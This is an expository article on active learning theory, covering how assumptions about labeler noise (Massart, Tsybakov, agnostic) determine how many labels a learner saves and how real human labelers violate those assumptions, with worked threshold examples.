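# Label-noise assumptions in selective sampling and how human labelers actually err

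## What does a learner that chooses its questions assume about the person answering?

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, a program chooses which examples a person will label. This person, the labeler, might sort emails into spam and not spam, or X-rays into healthy and diseased, and the program uses the answers to work out a rule for sorting new cases. Raw examples are usually cheap, but labeling them can be expensive. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million images that took 48,940 online workers more than two years to label. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, mentions speech recognition, where somebody has to mark where each phoneme begins and ends in the waveform. A program that asked only about examples whose labels it could not already infer might need far fewer answers. Theorists have proved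 that this is true in some settings, but their proofs also depend on what they assume about the labeler.

### Passive learning, pools and streams

In passive learning, the labeler labels inputs drawn at random, and the program (the "learner") fits a rule to the labeled data. An active learner uses the answers it already has to decide what to ask next. In the pool-based version, it has a large collection of unlabeled inputs and may ask about any of them in any order. In selective sampling, the inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide on the spot whether to ask for each label. The difference hardly matters for much of the theory. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, state their results for pools and add that all of them also hold for streams.

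In an older arrangement, the learner makes up its own inputs. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, point out that hired humans have trouble labeling such synthetic examples.

### Finding a threshold

The standard first example has inputs spread evenly over the interval [0,1]. Every input below some unknown point θ has the label −1, and every input from θ upward has the label +1. The inputs could be blood test results rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with a doctor who calls every patient at or above θ ill. If the learner estimates θ as t, it mislabels exactly the inputs between t and θ, so its error rate is |t − θ|. It aims to reduce this error rate to some small ε.

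A random input helps a passive learner only if it lands close to θ. The chance that it lands within ε above θ is ε, so the learner needs about 1/ε labels to get one that close, or about 100 when ε = 0.01.

With a pool, the learner can run a binary search. It asks first about the input at 0.5. If the answer is +1, θ is at most 0.5 and the learner can ignore the upper half; if the answer is −1, it can ignore the lower half. Each further question is about the midpoint of the remaining interval, so n answers leave an interval of width 2⁻ⁿ, and the learner needs about log₂(1/ε) answers. Seven answers leave a width of 1/128, which is below 0.01. (Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, get the error down to 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ by placing the final estimate in the middle of the interval.) The advantage over passive learning grows quickly as ε shrinks. Dasgupta notes that binary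 search needs about 20 labels where a passive learner needs a million. *Activized Learning* (2011) states more generally that, on thresholds, log₂(m) + 1 requests match what any given passive method achieves with m labels.

Selective sampling saves about as many labels, although the learner must take inputs as they arrive and cannot choose the midpoint. In a simple method due to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, the learner keeps every rule that agrees with all the answers so far and asks about a new input only if two of those rules disagree about it. For thresholds, this means asking only when the input falls between the highest input known to be −1 and the lowest known to be +1. If θ is 0.5, the learner asks about roughly nine of the first hundred inputs on average and can infer the other labels.

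### The basic quantities

To describe a labeler who makes mistakes, theorists write η(x) for the probability that the labeler answers +1 on input x. If the doctor would call a patient with a score of 0.6 ill nine times out of ten, then η(0.6) = 0.9. The majority answer on x is the more likely of the two, here +1, and the Bayes classifier is the rule that always gives it. The margin, |2η(x) − 1|, is the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. It ranges from 0, when both answers are equally likely, to 1, when one answer is certain, and is 0.8 for this patient.

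The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner can choose from, which in the example is all thresholds on [0,1]. Its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way, and is a measure of how rich the class is. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single input either label, but they can't label the left of two inputs +1 and the right one −1.

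Excess error is how much more often a learned rule disagrees with the labels than the best rule in the class does. When the best rule is also the Bayes classifier, Castro and Nowak write the excess error as an integral of the margin over the inputs on which the two rules differ. Suppose the doctor's true cut-off is 0.5 and she errs one time in ten on every patient. A learned cut-off of 0.6 differs from hers on a tenth of the inputs, each with a margin of 0.8, so its excess error is 0.08. A wrong rule therefore adds little excess error on inputs where the labeler is almost equally likely to give either label. A method's label complexity is the number of labels it needs to reach a given excess error ε.

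VC dimension largely determines how many labels a passive learner needs, but it is a much weaker guide to how many an active learner needs. Consider rules that answer +1 inside some interval and −1 outside it, a class of VC dimension 2. If the interval has a width of 0.01, every answer is −1 until a question lands inside it, and no ordering of the questions narrows the search. Hanneke and Yang cite intervals as a class for which, in the worst case, active learning does essentially no better than passive learning, even with a perfect labeler. Zhu remarks that exponential reductions in the number of labels typically appear only for fairly simple classes and under favorable noise.

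### One wrong answer

Binary search is efficient because it acts on each answer at once and never returns to it. Suppose θ is 0.3 and the labeler gets the first question wrong, answering −1 instead of +1 at 0.5. The learner discards everything below 0.5, including θ. It then asks about 0.75, 0.625 and so on, and gets the correct answer, +1, each time. These answers push the estimate down towards 0.5, where it stays, and the learned rule mislabels a fifth of all inputs. If a passive learner had a hundred random labels, one of them wrong, the error would move its best-fitting threshold little or not at all.

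Even a labeler who errs independently on only one answer in twenty has about a 30 per cent chance of making at least one error in seven questions. Early errors displace the result more than late ones. Averaged over the possible positions of θ, an error on the first question displaces it by about 1/4, an error on the second by about 1/8, and so on, halving each time. The expected displacement is therefore about half the error rate, or 0.025, which is more than twice the target of 0.01 and does not shrink with further questions.

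Balcan and colleagues attribute the problem to discarding a rule because of a single answer, which is safe only if some rule in the class agrees with every answer. In *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) describe the same weakness in every method that keeps a shrinking list of candidate rules, since one mishap may permanently remove the best rule.

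A more careful learner can wait for several answers before it discards anything, but how many it needs depends on how the labeler errs. The noise conditions named after Massart and Tsybakov therefore limit how close the answers may come to a coin flip, and on how many inputs. Agnostic analyses place no condition on the errors, but they generally guarantee smaller savings in labels.

### What the guarantees take for granted

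In most of this theory, the labeler is an "oracle" that receives x and returns a label drawn with probabilities η(x) and 1 − η(x). *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues) calls this model "motivated largely by its convenience for analysis". The model contains five assumptions. Most results need several of these, but few need all five.

1. *The majority answer is the answer wanted.* Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, posits a correct function and assumes that on every input the labeler is more likely to give its value than the opposite one. A mistake that the labeler makes consistently on some inputs breaks the assumption.

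2. *Some rule in the hypothesis class gives the majority answer on every input.* Hanneke and Yang require this in their noise-free, Massart and Tsybakov models and drop it in the agnostic one. A doctor who calls both very low and very high scores ill breaks it, since no single cut-off reproduces her answers.

3. *The chance of an error depends on the input alone.* Castro and Nowak let the label at x be +1 with probability η(x), whenever the question comes and whatever came before it. A labeler who tires, or who changes her mind halfway about what the category means, breaks this.

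4. *Errors on different questions are independent.* Nowak extends this to the same question asked twice. A labeler who has misread the instructions breaks it, and so does one who remembers what she said last time.

5. *Being chosen for a query does not change the answer.* In the model of Beygelzimer and colleagues, each input arrives with its label already attached but hidden, and a query merely uncovers it. A labeler who reasons that the program must be asking because the case is doubtful, and answers differently for that reason, breaks this.

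If the second assumption fails, the learner can do badly even when the labeler never errs. Dasgupta gives an example with four clusters of inputs on a line, where the two outer clusters together hold 90 per cent of the data. The learner starts with a few random labels, which will probably all come from the outer clusters, and then asks only about inputs close to its current threshold. It never asks about one of the small inner clusters and remains confident of a wrong label there. However many labels it requests, it converges on a threshold with 5 per cent error, although another threshold has only 2.5 per cent.

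Independence matters because it justifies the most obvious repair of binary search, asking each question several times and taking a majority vote. If a labeler errs on one answer in twenty, asking five times reduces the chance of a wrong majority to about 0.1 per cent, and the chance of any wrong turn in seven steps to less than 1 per cent. This takes 35 labels instead of 7, still far fewer than 100. But if the labeler simply repeats her first answer each time, the 35 labels give the learner no more information than 7 would.

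Huang and colleagues describe an ordinary case that violates the third assumption. Someone is sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball, and comes to a page selling basketball jerseys. She cannot say whether it counts. After several such pages she decides, and from then on she labels all of them without hesitation. Her answer to a jersey page therefore depends on when she sees it, and for a while she has no answer, which the usual oracle model does not allow for. Huang and colleagues prove that active learning can still succeed with such a labeler, but it needs extra queries, and their number grows with the time she takes to decide.

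None of the five assumptions requires the labeler to be equally reliable everywhere. This matters because a learner looking for a boundary tends to ask where the classes are hardest to tell apart. Balcan and colleagues call such strategies "noise seeking" because the most informative inputs are typically also the ones with the least reliable labels. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) likewise treats the chance of a wrong label as a function of both the labeler's accuracy and the learner's uncertainty about the input, so the choice of questions partly determines the error rate.

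Experiments have tested these assumptions on real people less often than one might expect. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) reviews methods for learning from several imperfect annotators and criticizes their designers for simulating the annotators with machine learning models, which may not capture how people label. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* uses crowd workers' behavior in one evaluation, but mainly to set the noise model, and a model generated most of the labels that the learner then requested.

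### Two standards of correctness

The word "correct" has two meanings in this literature. Hanneke and Yang score a rule by how often it disagrees with the labels, so the best possible rule always gives the labeler's majority answer. Nowak scores it against a correct function that exists independently of the labeler's answers. Both standards favor the same rule if the majority answer is always right, but they can favor very different rules if it isn't.

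Suppose the doctor always applies a cut-off of 0.4, but the disease begins at 0.5. Judged against her own majority answers, she is a perfect labeler. Her margin is 1 on every input, a threshold reproduces all her answers, and seven questions locate her cut-off to within 0.01. Judged against the truth, however, she is wrong about one patient in ten, and the learner will be wrong about nearly the same patients. In general, if a learned rule differs from the majority answer on a share *a* of inputs, and the majority answer differs from the truth on a share *b*, the learned rule is wrong on a share between |*a* − *b*| and *a* + *b*. More labels from the same person can shrink *a* but not *b*, and no one can estimate *b* from her answers alone.

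*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (2015) separates the standards by adding a second labeler. A medical resident labels images cheaply, a physician labels them at a higher price, and the learner is judged only on how well it agrees with the physician. The resident may be wrong on any input, and the errors need not be spread evenly. The learner can try to predict where the two will differ, but it has to buy some of the physician's labels to do so. This scheme treats the physician's labels as the truth, although the same question could arise about her.

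For some tasks it is doubtful that an outside truth exists. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, object that active learning usually presupposes a single true label for each item, even in tasks such as detecting hate speech, where people may reasonably disagree. They distinguish annotation error from plausible variation between people, and variation in one annotator's answers from variation across annotators on one item. The second distinction matters for η(x). Suppose six of ten annotators call a comment hateful, and all ten would give the same answer if asked again. If the learner questions only one annotator, η(x) is 0 or 1, and repeating the question adds nothing. If it sends each question to a randomly chosen member of the group, η(x) is 0.6, the margin is only 0.2, and repeated questions gradually reveal the majority answer,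 which four of the ten annotators would still call wrong.

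## How many labels can be saved under each noise assumption?

A learner usually has to ask a labeler more than once to find the majority answer on some kind of input, and how often depends on the margin there. With a margin of m, the labeler gives the likelier answer with probability 1/2 + m/2. The share of +1 answers among n independent answers typically differs from its true value by about 1/(2√n). This error shrinks to m/2, the distance between the true value and an even split, once n reaches 1/m². A margin of 0.6 therefore takes about 3 answers, a margin of 0.2 about 25, and a margin of 0.05 about 400. With that many answers, the observed majority can still be wrong up to one time in six, and a learner that wants more certainty needs a modest multiple of 1/m² answers.

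The noise conditions limit how small m can get, or how many inputs can have a small m. For thresholds, these limits are enough to calculate the label savings by hand, and the results agree with the theorems Hanneke and Yang proved for hypothesis classes in general.

### Six conditions and how they nest

Hanneke and Yang compare six conditions, which the table restates in terms of the margin. C and *a* are constants.

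| Condition | Requirement | Must some rule in the class give the majority answer everywhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free | The margin is 1 on every input | Yes |
| Massart, β < 1/2 | The margin is at least 1 − 2β on every input | Yes |
| Tsybakov, ρ > 0 | For every t > 0, the share of inputs with margin at most t is at most C·t^ρ | Yes |
| Benign, ν | The majority answer disagrees with the labels on at most a share ν of inputs | Yes |
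| Bernstein class, α | A rule in the class that differs from the best one on a share p of inputs has excess error of at least (p/*a*)^(1/α) | No |
| Agnostic, ν | The best rule in the class disagrees with the labels on at most a share ν of inputs | No |

The noise exponent ρ describes how quickly the labeler becomes reliable as inputs move away from the boundary. Suppose patients' scores are spread evenly and the doctor's margin grows in proportion to a patient's distance from her cut-off. The share of patients with margin at most t is proportional to t, so ρ = 1. If her margin instead grows with the square of the distance, she is close to guessing over a wider band of scores, and ρ falls to 1/2. Many papers instead use α = ρ/(1 + ρ), which runs from 0 to 1.

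Massart's condition rules out labels that are nearly coin flips, which is a strong assumption about a person who sees borderline cases. In *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) describe it as too rigid for inputs such as blurry images and ambiguous text. They compare it with Tsybakov's condition using logistic regression, a standard model in which η(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 across the boundary. In this model, Tsybakov's condition requires only that few inputs lie close to the boundary, whereas Massart's requires a gap around the boundary that contains no inputs.

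A noise-free labeler satisfies all six conditions. A Massart labeler satisfies Tsybakov's condition for any ρ if C is large enough, because no input has a margin below 1 − 2β. She is also benign with ν = β, and every benign labeler is agnostic with the same ν.

Tsybakov's condition implies the Bernstein condition with α = ρ/(1 + ρ). If a rule differs from the majority answer on a share p of inputs, and t is chosen so that C·t^ρ = p/2, then at most half of those inputs have a margin of t or less. The rest contribute an excess error of at least t·p/2. Since t is proportional to p^(1/ρ), the excess error is at least a constant times p^(1 + 1/ρ), or p^(1/α).

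Agnostic noise drops the requirement in the last column, so its ν combines the labeler's inconsistency with the class's failure to fit her labels. If the doctor calls everyone above her cut-off ill, and also the 5 per cent of patients with the lowest scores, the best single cut-off disagrees with her on 5 per cent of patients, so ν is 0.05 even though she labels consistently.

### Massart and Tsybakov noise on thresholds

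Under Massart noise, the doctor's margin is at least m = 1 − 2β everywhere. An active learner can limit its queries to the region where the cut-off might still lie, and it needs about 1/m² labels to halve that region. It needs about log₂(1/ε) halvings, so the total is about log₂(1/ε)/(1 − 2β)² labels. With β = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, that is about 20 labels.

A passive learner can't choose which inputs are labeled. A cut-off displaced by a distance w has excess error m·w, so the learner has to locate the true cut-off to within w = ε/m. This takes about 1/m² labels inside a region of that width, but only a share w of random inputs fall there. The learner therefore needs about (1/m²)/w = 1/((1 − 2β)ε) labels in total, or about 170 in the same example.

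With Tsybakov noise, the margin shrinks as the learner nears the cut-off. For example, when ρ = 1, the margin can equal the distance from the cut-off. A cut-off displaced by w then has excess error of about w², ignoring constants, because the labels of the inputs it gets wrong are nearly random. For ε = 0.01, the learner only has to get within 0.1 of the true cut-off. The margin at that distance is 0.1, so the active learner needs about 100 answers there. Earlier, wider rounds have larger margins and need fewer answers. Only one random input in ten falls in this region, so the passive learner needs about 1,000.

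For a general ρ, the same steps give a region of width ε^(ρ/(1+ρ)) and a margin of ε^(1/(1+ρ)) at its edge. The active learner needs about ε^(−2/(1+ρ)) labels and the passive learner about ε^(−(2+ρ)/(1+ρ)). In the α notation, these label counts are ε^(2α−2) and ε^(α−2).

These are also the exponents in the general theorems. For passive learning under Tsybakov noise, the best upper and lower bounds differed by a logarithmic factor for twenty years, until Hanneke and colleagues closed the gap in August 2026. Passive learning needs ε^(α−2) times (d + log(1/δ)) labels, up to a constant, where d is the VC dimension and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Active learning therefore needs fewer labels than any passive method.

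### The price of agnostic noise

An agnostic guarantee has to hold for the worst possible arrangement of errors. Kääriäinen brought an argument based on one simple bad arrangement into active learning in 2006, and Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford refined it in 2009.

Suppose a fifth of all patients have exactly the same score. The doctor never errs on the other patients, but on this group she is almost guessing, giving one answer with probability 0.525 and the other with probability 0.475. The learner does not know which answer is more likely. The best rule disagrees with her on 0.2 × 0.475 of all inputs, so ν = 0.095. If the learner picks the wrong answer for the group, its excess error is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

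To reach an excess error below 0.01, the learner must distinguish a coin that lands heads 52.5 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 47.5 per cent. The margin is 0.05, so this takes about 400 labels. No cleverer strategy would help, because the learner already knows everything else and asks only useful questions. In general, the group makes up a share 2ν of inputs and has a margin of ε/(2ν), so the number of labels needed is of order ν²/ε².

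A passive learner needs the same 400 answers from the group, but only a fifth of its random labels come from that group, so it needs 2,000 labels. The number of labels it needs is of order ν/ε². The active learner needs fewer labels by a factor of about 1/ν, and if ν stays fixed, this factor does not grow as ε shrinks.

A doctor with a 10% chance of error on every patient also has ν = 0.1. If the errors can be assumed to be evenly spread in this way, the Massart rate applies with β = 0.1, and the learner needs about 16 labels for ε = 0.001. If the only assumption is ν = 0.1, the guarantee is of order 10,000 labels. The doctor's overall error rate is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to the savings, which depend on whether her errors can be concentrated on a few inputs.

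The near coin flips can also come from a labeler who doesn't hesitate and would repeat each answer exactly. If her answers alternate in a fine pattern that no rule in the class can follow, they look much like coin flips to the learner.

The term of order ν²/ε² in the number of labels only becomes noticeable when ε is smaller than ν. A learner can avoid it by aiming only for an error rate of the same order as the noise. Price and Zhou (2023) adopt this goal in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*. If some algorithm can reach it with m* queries for a given class and input distribution, theirs does so with about m* times the logarithm of the number of rules in the class.

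### The savings in numbers

The table applies these rates to an easy class, such as thresholds, at two levels of accuracy. It omits constants, dimension and logarithms, except for the factor log₂(1/ε) in the active-learning entries for noise-free and Massart labels. Without that factor, those entries would not depend on ε.

| Condition | Passive, ε = 0.01 | Active, ε = 0.01 | Passive, ε = 0.001 | Active, ε = 0.001 |
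|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free | 100 | 7 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Massart, β = 0.2 | 170 | 20 | 1,700 | 30 |
| Tsybakov, ρ = 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| Agnostic, ν = 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Agnostic, ν = 0.3 | 3,000 | 900 | 300,000 | 90,000 |

At ε = 0.01, active learning reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of roughly 10 under Massart noise, Tsybakov noise, and agnostic noise with ν = 0.1. At ε = 0.001, the factor rises to about 60 under Massart noise and about 32 under Tsybakov noise, but under agnostic noise it is still 10 or about 3, depending on ν. The savings are exponential in the first two rows, polynomial under Tsybakov noise, and no more than a factor of about 1/ν under agnostic noise.

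### Classes on which questions help less

All of this holds for thresholds, where a few answers rule out most of the class. Intervals are much harder, as the earlier narrow-interval example showed. Hanneke and Yang measure the difference with the star number, *s*.

The star number is defined by comparing one rule in the class, the reference, with rival rules. A set of inputs qualifies if, for each input in it, some rival differs from the reference on that input and on no other input in the set. The star number is the size of the largest qualifying set for any choice of reference. If the labeler's answers all match the reference, the learner has to check every input in such a set, because it can't rule out the rival that differs on an input it skipped.

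The star number *s* is 2 for thresholds, since only the nearest input on each side of the cut-off can change its label alone. For intervals it is infinite, because when the reference classifier labels every input −1, a tiny interval around any one input changes that label and no other. It is also infinite for rectangles and for linear boundaries in two or more dimensions. If intervals on [0,1] must be at least *w* wide, *s* is about 2/*w*.

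Without noise, a learner needs at least min(*s*, 1/ε) labels in the worst case, up to a constant, so active learning improves on the passive rate of 1/ε only if *s* is finite. The same is true under Massart noise. For intervals with β = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, for example, the active figure rises from 20 to about 170, which is the passive figure.

The main surprise of Hanneke and Yang's paper was that Tsybakov noise behaves differently. When ρ is at most 1, every class with a finite VC dimension needs about ε^(−2/(1+ρ)) labels, whatever its star number. At ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, intervals and thresholds both need about 100 labels, while a passive learner needs about 1,000. When ρ is above 1, hard classes such as intervals need about 1/ε labels, which is still fewer than a passive learner needs. At ρ = 3 and ε = 0.01, an active learner needs about 10 labels for thresholds and 100 for intervals, while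 a passive learner needs about 320.

The method saves labels by giving up on inputs that are too hard to decide. In the model, a second request for the same label returns the same answer, so the method divides the inputs into small cells within which the majority answer hardly ever changes, and asks about different inputs in one cell until a majority emerges. If a cell uses too many labels, the method abandons it. A cell that is hard to decide must have a small margin, so a mistake there adds little excess error. For easy classes, a final stage treats the majority answers as noise-free labels and chooses questions accordingly.

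This saving can disappear under the weaker Bernstein condition. Tsybakov's condition limits the total share of inputs whose labels are close to coin flips, but the Bernstein condition only limits the share of them on which any one rule disagrees with the best rule. Every label can therefore be close to a coin flip, as long as each competing rule disagrees with the best one only on a small patch of inputs. Suppose each patch covers a share ε^α of the inputs and has a margin of ε^(1−α). There are ε^(−α) patches, and each requires ε^(2α−2) labels, so the total is ε^(α−2), the same as for passive learning. Hanneke and Yang proved that this can happen in classes with an infinite star number. The two conditions are equivalent up to a logarithmic factor for passive learning, so an analyst can treat them as interchangeable there but not in active learning.

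### Asking only where the surviving rules disagree

Most algorithms with agnostic guarantees extend the method of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, which drops a rule as soon as one label contradicts it. Balcan and colleagues introduced the first such extension, A². *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) recounts that A² works in rounds, each time requesting a batch of labels from the current region of disagreement.

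1. The learner starts with every rule in the class as a candidate.
2. It finds the region of disagreement, meaning all inputs on which at least two candidates give different answers.
3. It takes random inputs from that region and asks for their labels. It skips inputs outside the region, where all candidates agree and a label would count equally for or against each of them.
4. It compares the candidates' error rates on the new labels, and removes a candidate only if its error rate exceeds the lowest one by more than chance could explain.
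5. It works out the new, smaller region and repeats the process until the remaining candidates differ in error by less than ε.

For thresholds under Massart noise, each halving of the region takes about the same number of labels, because two cut-offs a quarter of the region apart always differ on a quarter of the questions. Under agnostic noise, later rounds need many more labels, because the region shrinks while the errors may all lie inside it. Once the region holds a share 2ν of the inputs, its labels may be no more accurate than random guesses.

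The fourth step protects the best rule from a single wrong answer but requires many questions. *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) attributes the method's high label use to its conservative query rule, which triggers a question whenever two candidates disagree, however many others agree.

Hanneke's disagreement coefficient is the ratio of the size of the region of disagreement to the error r of the remaining candidates. For thresholds, candidates with error up to r disagree only within a distance r of the true cut-off on either side, so the region has size 2r and the coefficient is 2. For intervals, suppose the labeler answers −1 everywhere. Every interval of width up to r is still a candidate, and together these intervals cover all the inputs, so the region never shrinks and the coefficient grows as 1/r. Hanneke and Yang showed that, in the worst case over input distributions,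 the coefficient equals the smaller of *s* and 1/ε.

### A gain for every class under agnostic noise

The best general upper bound for the agnostic case long multiplied ν²/ε² by the smaller of *s* and 1/(ν + ε), a factor absent from the lower bound. For intervals and straight-line boundaries, whose star number is infinite, the product is about ν/ε², the passive rate, so no known algorithm could guarantee any saving. Hanneke and Yang left open whether the factor was necessary.

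Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that, for every hypothesis class, the leading term of the optimal number of queries is smaller than the passive requirement by a factor proportional to ν. This term dominates when ε is small compared with ν, and it doesn't include the disagreement coefficient or any similar quantity. Multiplying the passive rate of ν/ε² by ν gives ν²/ε², the order of the coin-flip bound.

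Hanneke and colleagues explain the idea in their work on passive learning, which uses a similar strategy. If two rules both have nearly the lowest error but disagree on many inputs, the labels on those inputs must be close to evenly split, since otherwise one rule would do clearly worse. The learner can find such pairs of rules, set aside the noisy region where they disagree, and learn there separately. In the coin example, this region would be the fifth of patients on whom the doctor is nearly guessing.

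The theorem guarantees a smaller saving when the noise is low. Hanneke and Yang's lower bound has a second term, the smaller of *s* and 1/ε. For intervals the two terms are equal when ν = √ε, so at ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 each is about 100. If ν falls to 0.01, the first term drops to 1 but the second is still 100, and the passive figure is about 200. So on a hard class with a careful labeler, most of the saving disappears, because the learner uses most of its labels to search for the interval and hardly any to overcome noise.

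### Computing time and unlabeled inputs

These theorems cover the number of labels but not computing time, which can be prohibitive even for simple classes. Many disagreement-based algorithms need to find the rule that makes the fewest errors on noisy data. This is NP-hard even for halfspaces, rules that answer +1 on one side of a straight boundary, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) replaces this step with weighted least-squares regression, which can often be solved quickly, and lets the learned rule decline to answer on some inputs. Price and Zhou proved that, for classes in general, improving on the logarithmic overhead of their own algorithm is also NP-hard.

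Saving labels also requires unlabeled inputs, and the savings depend on how those inputs are distributed. Halfspaces have an infinite star number, so there are always input distributions that prevent large savings, but many do not. In *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, Sharma (2026) showed when a learner with a pool and noise-free labels needs only a number of labels proportional to log(1/ε). For boundaries through the origin, it is enough that no boundary contains a positive share of the inputs and that every range of directions, or its mirror image, contains some inputs. Without either property, some distributions force the learner to request about 1/ε labels.

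Even with both properties, the learner may have to search an enormous pool. Sharma showed that in three or more dimensions, for any pool size fixed in advance, some distribution with both properties pushes the label count back to 1/ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2024 that learning boundaries that need not pass through the origin, with normally distributed inputs, requires at least n/(ε log m) labels, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions and m is the pool size. The pool therefore has to grow roughly exponentially in 1/ε before a logarithmic number of labels is possible. Hanneke and Yang assume an inexhaustible supply of unlabeled inputs and expect their methods to use a great many.

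### Savings in practice

Practical results vary a good deal. Hanneke and Yang cite a 2012 survey by Settles for applications in which active learning often cut the number of labels significantly. More recent experiments with neural networks are less encouraging.

Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, trained a standard image classifier on three datasets, two of small images in 10 and 100 categories and one of larger scenes in 6. They added 500 labels at a time, up to a total of 10,000 to 30,000, and ran every test 20 times. Established active learning methods for choosing which images to label improved average test accuracy over all rounds by only 1 to 4 per cent compared with random choice. Creating altered copies of the training images and pretraining the network on other data need fewer resources, and with randomly chosen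 labels they raised the same measure by up to 60 per cent.

Even with these techniques in use, active learning methods that choose the inputs on which the classifier is least certain beat random choice by a small but statistically significant margin, while methods that choose a diverse set of inputs did not do so consistently. Active learning also took more computing time, because the learner has to train a new classifier after every batch, which meant 20 to 60 times in these experiments.

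A 1 to 4 per cent lift in accuracy can mean a much larger percentage saving in labels, because where the accuracy curve is nearly flat, a passive learner might need thousands of extra labels to gain one percentage point. The average also includes early rounds, when the theory predicts the smallest advantage. Still, the results show nothing like the exponential savings on thresholds, and there is little reason to expect them. A neural network can represent vastly more rules than a single cut-off can, and the methods that Werner and colleagues tested choose which labels to request using heuristics that lack the guarantees above.

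Human behavior during labeling can't explain the modest lifts either. The experimenters took labels from finished datasets, hid them, and revealed each one on request, so no labeler could tire or answer differently because the learner had picked a hard case.

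## How do these assumptions limit queries in a stream or to a demonstrator?

The label counts so far apply to inputs drawn at random from one fixed distribution. At a clinic, that distribution shifts when a flu wave or a new referral rule changes who comes in. When a program learns to drive from a person, its own actions also change what it sees next. Tsybakov's condition limits the share of inputs with small margins, but that share is undefined without a fixed distribution. Analyses of streams therefore count the small-margin inputs that appear in the stream.

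### Counting the hard rounds

In each of the T rounds of online selective sampling, the learner predicts an input's label and then decides whether to query it. Without a query, the learner never finds out whether it was right, but every prediction counts towards its regret. Regret is the expected number of extra disagreements with the labeler, compared with a rule that always gives the majority answer. Each prediction that differs from the majority answer adds the input's margin to the regret, and dividing the regret by T gives the average excess error per round.

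To cover every possible sequence, theorists let an adversary choose the inputs. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance, while an adaptive one picks each input after seeing the learner's earlier questions and their answers. Neither controls the labeler, whose answers still follow η(x). *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona, 2009) points out that a learner can't simply ask all its questions at the start, because an adversary could send uninformative inputs then.

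T_ε, the number of rounds whose input has a margin of at most ε, replaces the noise condition. If 30 of 1,000 patients have margins of 0.1 or less, T_0.1 is 30. Under Massart noise, T_ε is 0 for every ε below 1 − 2β. Under Tsybakov noise with randomly drawn inputs, T_ε is at most about C·ε^ρ·T. An adversary that sends only borderline cases can make T_ε equal to T, and the learner could then query in every round and still meet the guarantees.

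Hanneke and Yang, in *Toward a General Theory of Online Selective Sampling*, describe this setting as much less well understood than pool-based active learning. Their earlier results for pools and random streams cover only the rule learned at the end, not the mistakes made while learning it.

### Linear models of the labeler

An early line of work assumes that a label's expected value is a fixed linear function of the input. Each label y is −1 or +1, and E[y] = u·x, where x is the input, a d-dimensional vector scaled to length 1, and u is an unknown weight vector, also of length 1. The probability of a +1 is then (1 + u·x)/2, and the margin is |u·x|.

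This assumption is a strong claim about a person, because it fixes how quickly the labeler becomes reliable away from the boundary as well as where the boundary lies. It doesn't fit a doctor who uses a sharp cut-off, or one who mislabels 5 per cent of patients whatever their scores. It also implies a very unreliable labeler when the inputs have many dimensions. If inputs are spread evenly over all directions in 100 dimensions, the average margin is only about 0.08. The algorithms below can work with a larger set of features derived from the inputs (through a kernel), which loosens the assumption but doesn't remove it.

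The algorithm of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, called BBQ, estimates u by a form of least squares. It decides whether to ask without using the labeler's answers. It computes a number r, which measures how poorly its earlier questions cover the direction of the new input. If it has asked N times about inputs in exactly that direction, and about nothing else, r is 1/(N + 2). In round t it asks if r is above t^(−κ), where the user sets κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 1/2, the threshold in the millionth round is 0.001, so the learner asks only if it has asked fewer than about 1,000 questions in that direction. Over T rounds it asks roughly d·T^κ questions, up to a logarithmic factor.

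A second version of BBQ takes a target accuracy ε. With high probability, it estimates the margin to within ε whenever it does not ask for a label, and it asks for about d/ε² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the earlier figure of 1/m² answers, with ε in place of m, multiplied by the number of dimensions d. The best previous bound, due to Strehl and Littman, was d³/ε⁴. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the new bound is 1,000 labels and the older one is 10 million, although only the older bound holds against adaptive adversaries as well as oblivious ones. When Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues ran the second version on 10,000 simulated inputs, with labels generated from the linear model itself, its estimates were far more accurate than guaranteed.

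*Robust Selective Sampling from Single and Multiple Teachers* (Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan, 2010) handles adaptive adversaries with a rule that does use the answers. Its learner estimates u·x and computes an uncertainty θ such that, with high probability, the estimate is within θ of the true value in every round. If the estimate is further from zero than θ, it has the same sign as u·x, which determines the majority answer, so the learner doesn't ask. Otherwise it asks. For every ε, ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is at most ε·T_ε + d/ε and its number of queries at most T_ε + d²/ε². The learner doesn't have to know which ε makes these bounds smallest.

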